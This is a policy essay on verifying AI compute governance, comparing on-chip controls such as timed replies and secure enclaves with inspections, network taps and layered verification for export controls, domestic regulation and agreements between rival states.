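*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines whether technical controls inside chips can replace enforcement by institutions. For smuggling, they mostly can't. Timing a chip's reply can show that the chip is probably where it should be, but officials still have to search warehouses and prosecute brokers. Avellar describes such methods as ways of detecting violations, which officials then have to investigate and punish.

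Relying on visits alone would also seriously weaken control, because BIS has too few people to check more than a small fraction of exported chips. Avellar suggests using timed replies first and arranging a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Avellar adds that a control can be worth having even if smugglers can sometimes evade it, provided it makes evasion more expensive.

Neither timed replies nor visits would catch a forbidden customer who rents chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting as the easiest way around controls on physical exports. Better chip tracking could push more buyers towards renting. Avellar suggests that if export rules covered rented chips, cloud companies could check customers' stated plans against public records of their business.

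Replacing open inspection with secure enclaves is safest for domestic companies. A regulator can demand entry, question employees and fine a company that obstructs it. The company also doesn't control the chip maker's keys. Ansari lists attestation from trusted execution environments (TEEs) among the tools best suited to domestic regulation, along with cloud records, identity checks, software that recognises training, and licences.

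Suppose the chance of a break is only 10%. The enclave alone would then have a 90% chance of catching at least one of three violations. Adding occasional visits, each with only a 20% chance of exposing a violation, perhaps by finding a tampered server, would raise this to 95%, slightly better than the 94% for full inspections alone. A regulator could therefore make far fewer visits, but ending them would remove an inexpensive protection against a hidden break.

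A company could still split its work so that no single provider sees the whole job. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations. Every server could send an accurate report and every site could pass inspection. To find the violation, the regulator would have to combine records from different cloud companies, and it would have little control over chips in other countries.

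Between rival powers, replacing either approach with the other is dangerous. The verifier needs enclaves to learn much about what the chips computed, but without inspectors it has to trust machines in its rival's buildings.

Harack and colleagues describe two designs for such an agreement. One uses the TEEs already in leading chips to produce hashes that commit the prover to its code and data. The other uses new network equipment to produce such hashes for all the traffic. In both designs, the prover later gives the original data to a neutral data centre, which checks it against the hashes and tests whether the work followed the rules.

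Both designs also assume that the two sides inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously, so inspectors would have to stay even if the two sides chose the TEE design. Cankaya likewise expects physical monitoring to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, and would treat seals and signing keys only as extra protection.

If rivals had to give up one approach, they would lose less by dropping chip TEEs than by dropping the taps, guards and small trusted room. The taps and the room could still provide evidence about content without TEEs, but a verifier would have little reason to believe evidence from a TEE in an unguarded building. This depends on engineers turning the tap designs into working equipment, which they have not yet done at full scale.

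### The case for independent layers

Baker and colleagues would combine six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They define a layer as a set of similar controls that covers all four of the verifier's checks, so a complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Several power meters would not count as a layer if none could detect a hidden site.

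The argument for layers rests on multiplication. Harack and colleagues give the example of one control that a cheat has a 20% chance of defeating and another with a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is

*0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,*

or 1%. Two leaky controls can therefore do better than either could alone, and the verifier doesn't need to know in advance which one will fail.

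Layers can also make each other harder to defeat, because evading one may expose a cheater to another. Baker and colleagues imagine a prover who hides a data centre from satellites by building it underwater. Few companies know how to do that, so the prover might have to hire one, and one of its employees could reveal the project.

Independence is difficult to achieve, however. Harack and colleagues suggest running their TEE and network designs in parallel, since the two rely on different hardware for evidence. But both use the neutral data centre, so a single flaw there could defeat both. If there were a 3% chance of such a flaw, the chance of both controls failing in the example above would be about 4% instead of 1%.

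Researchers also disagree about how much human sources add. Baker and colleagues count human sources as three of the six layers but say their effectiveness is unclear. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower schemes can help in open settings such as academic research, but not in military or secret government projects, where the state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. If Harack and colleagues are right, an agreement between rivals has fewer than six dependable layers. Intelligence agencies could still help, since they don't need the other government's permission.

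A government may pay for a new control by cutting the budget for an existing one, which in practice means replacing part of the old control. In the model, suppose paying for the enclave halves the inspectors' chance of catching a violation, from 60% to 30%. The enclave and the reduced inspections together would catch 63% of single violations, barely more than full inspections alone. Their chance of catching at least one of three violations would be only 83%, compared with 94% for full inspections alone.

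Each added control also gives someone another opportunity to see the prover's secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that a combination of controls may intrude on a state's security more than any one of them would, though methods that release only a verdict can limit this.

Adding layers also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each layer independently has a 5% chance a year of wrongly accusing an honest prover, two layers have about a 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and six have about 26%. The verifier could instead act only when two layers agree. With two layers, this would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but in the model it would also cut the chance of catching a single violation from 79% to 28.5%, which is lower than with either control alone.

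It is better to let one alarm start an inquiry but require more evidence before imposing a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then, if necessary, moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned, and partial penalties. Investigators might also have to decide whether to blame a cloud company or its customer. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that failing to report one could suggest involvement in it.

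Cankaya wants both sides to test the system first to learn which faults are common. They would then agree on a series of steps, each revealing more information, that ends with a finding of either technical error or cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning about acting on ambiguous evidence.
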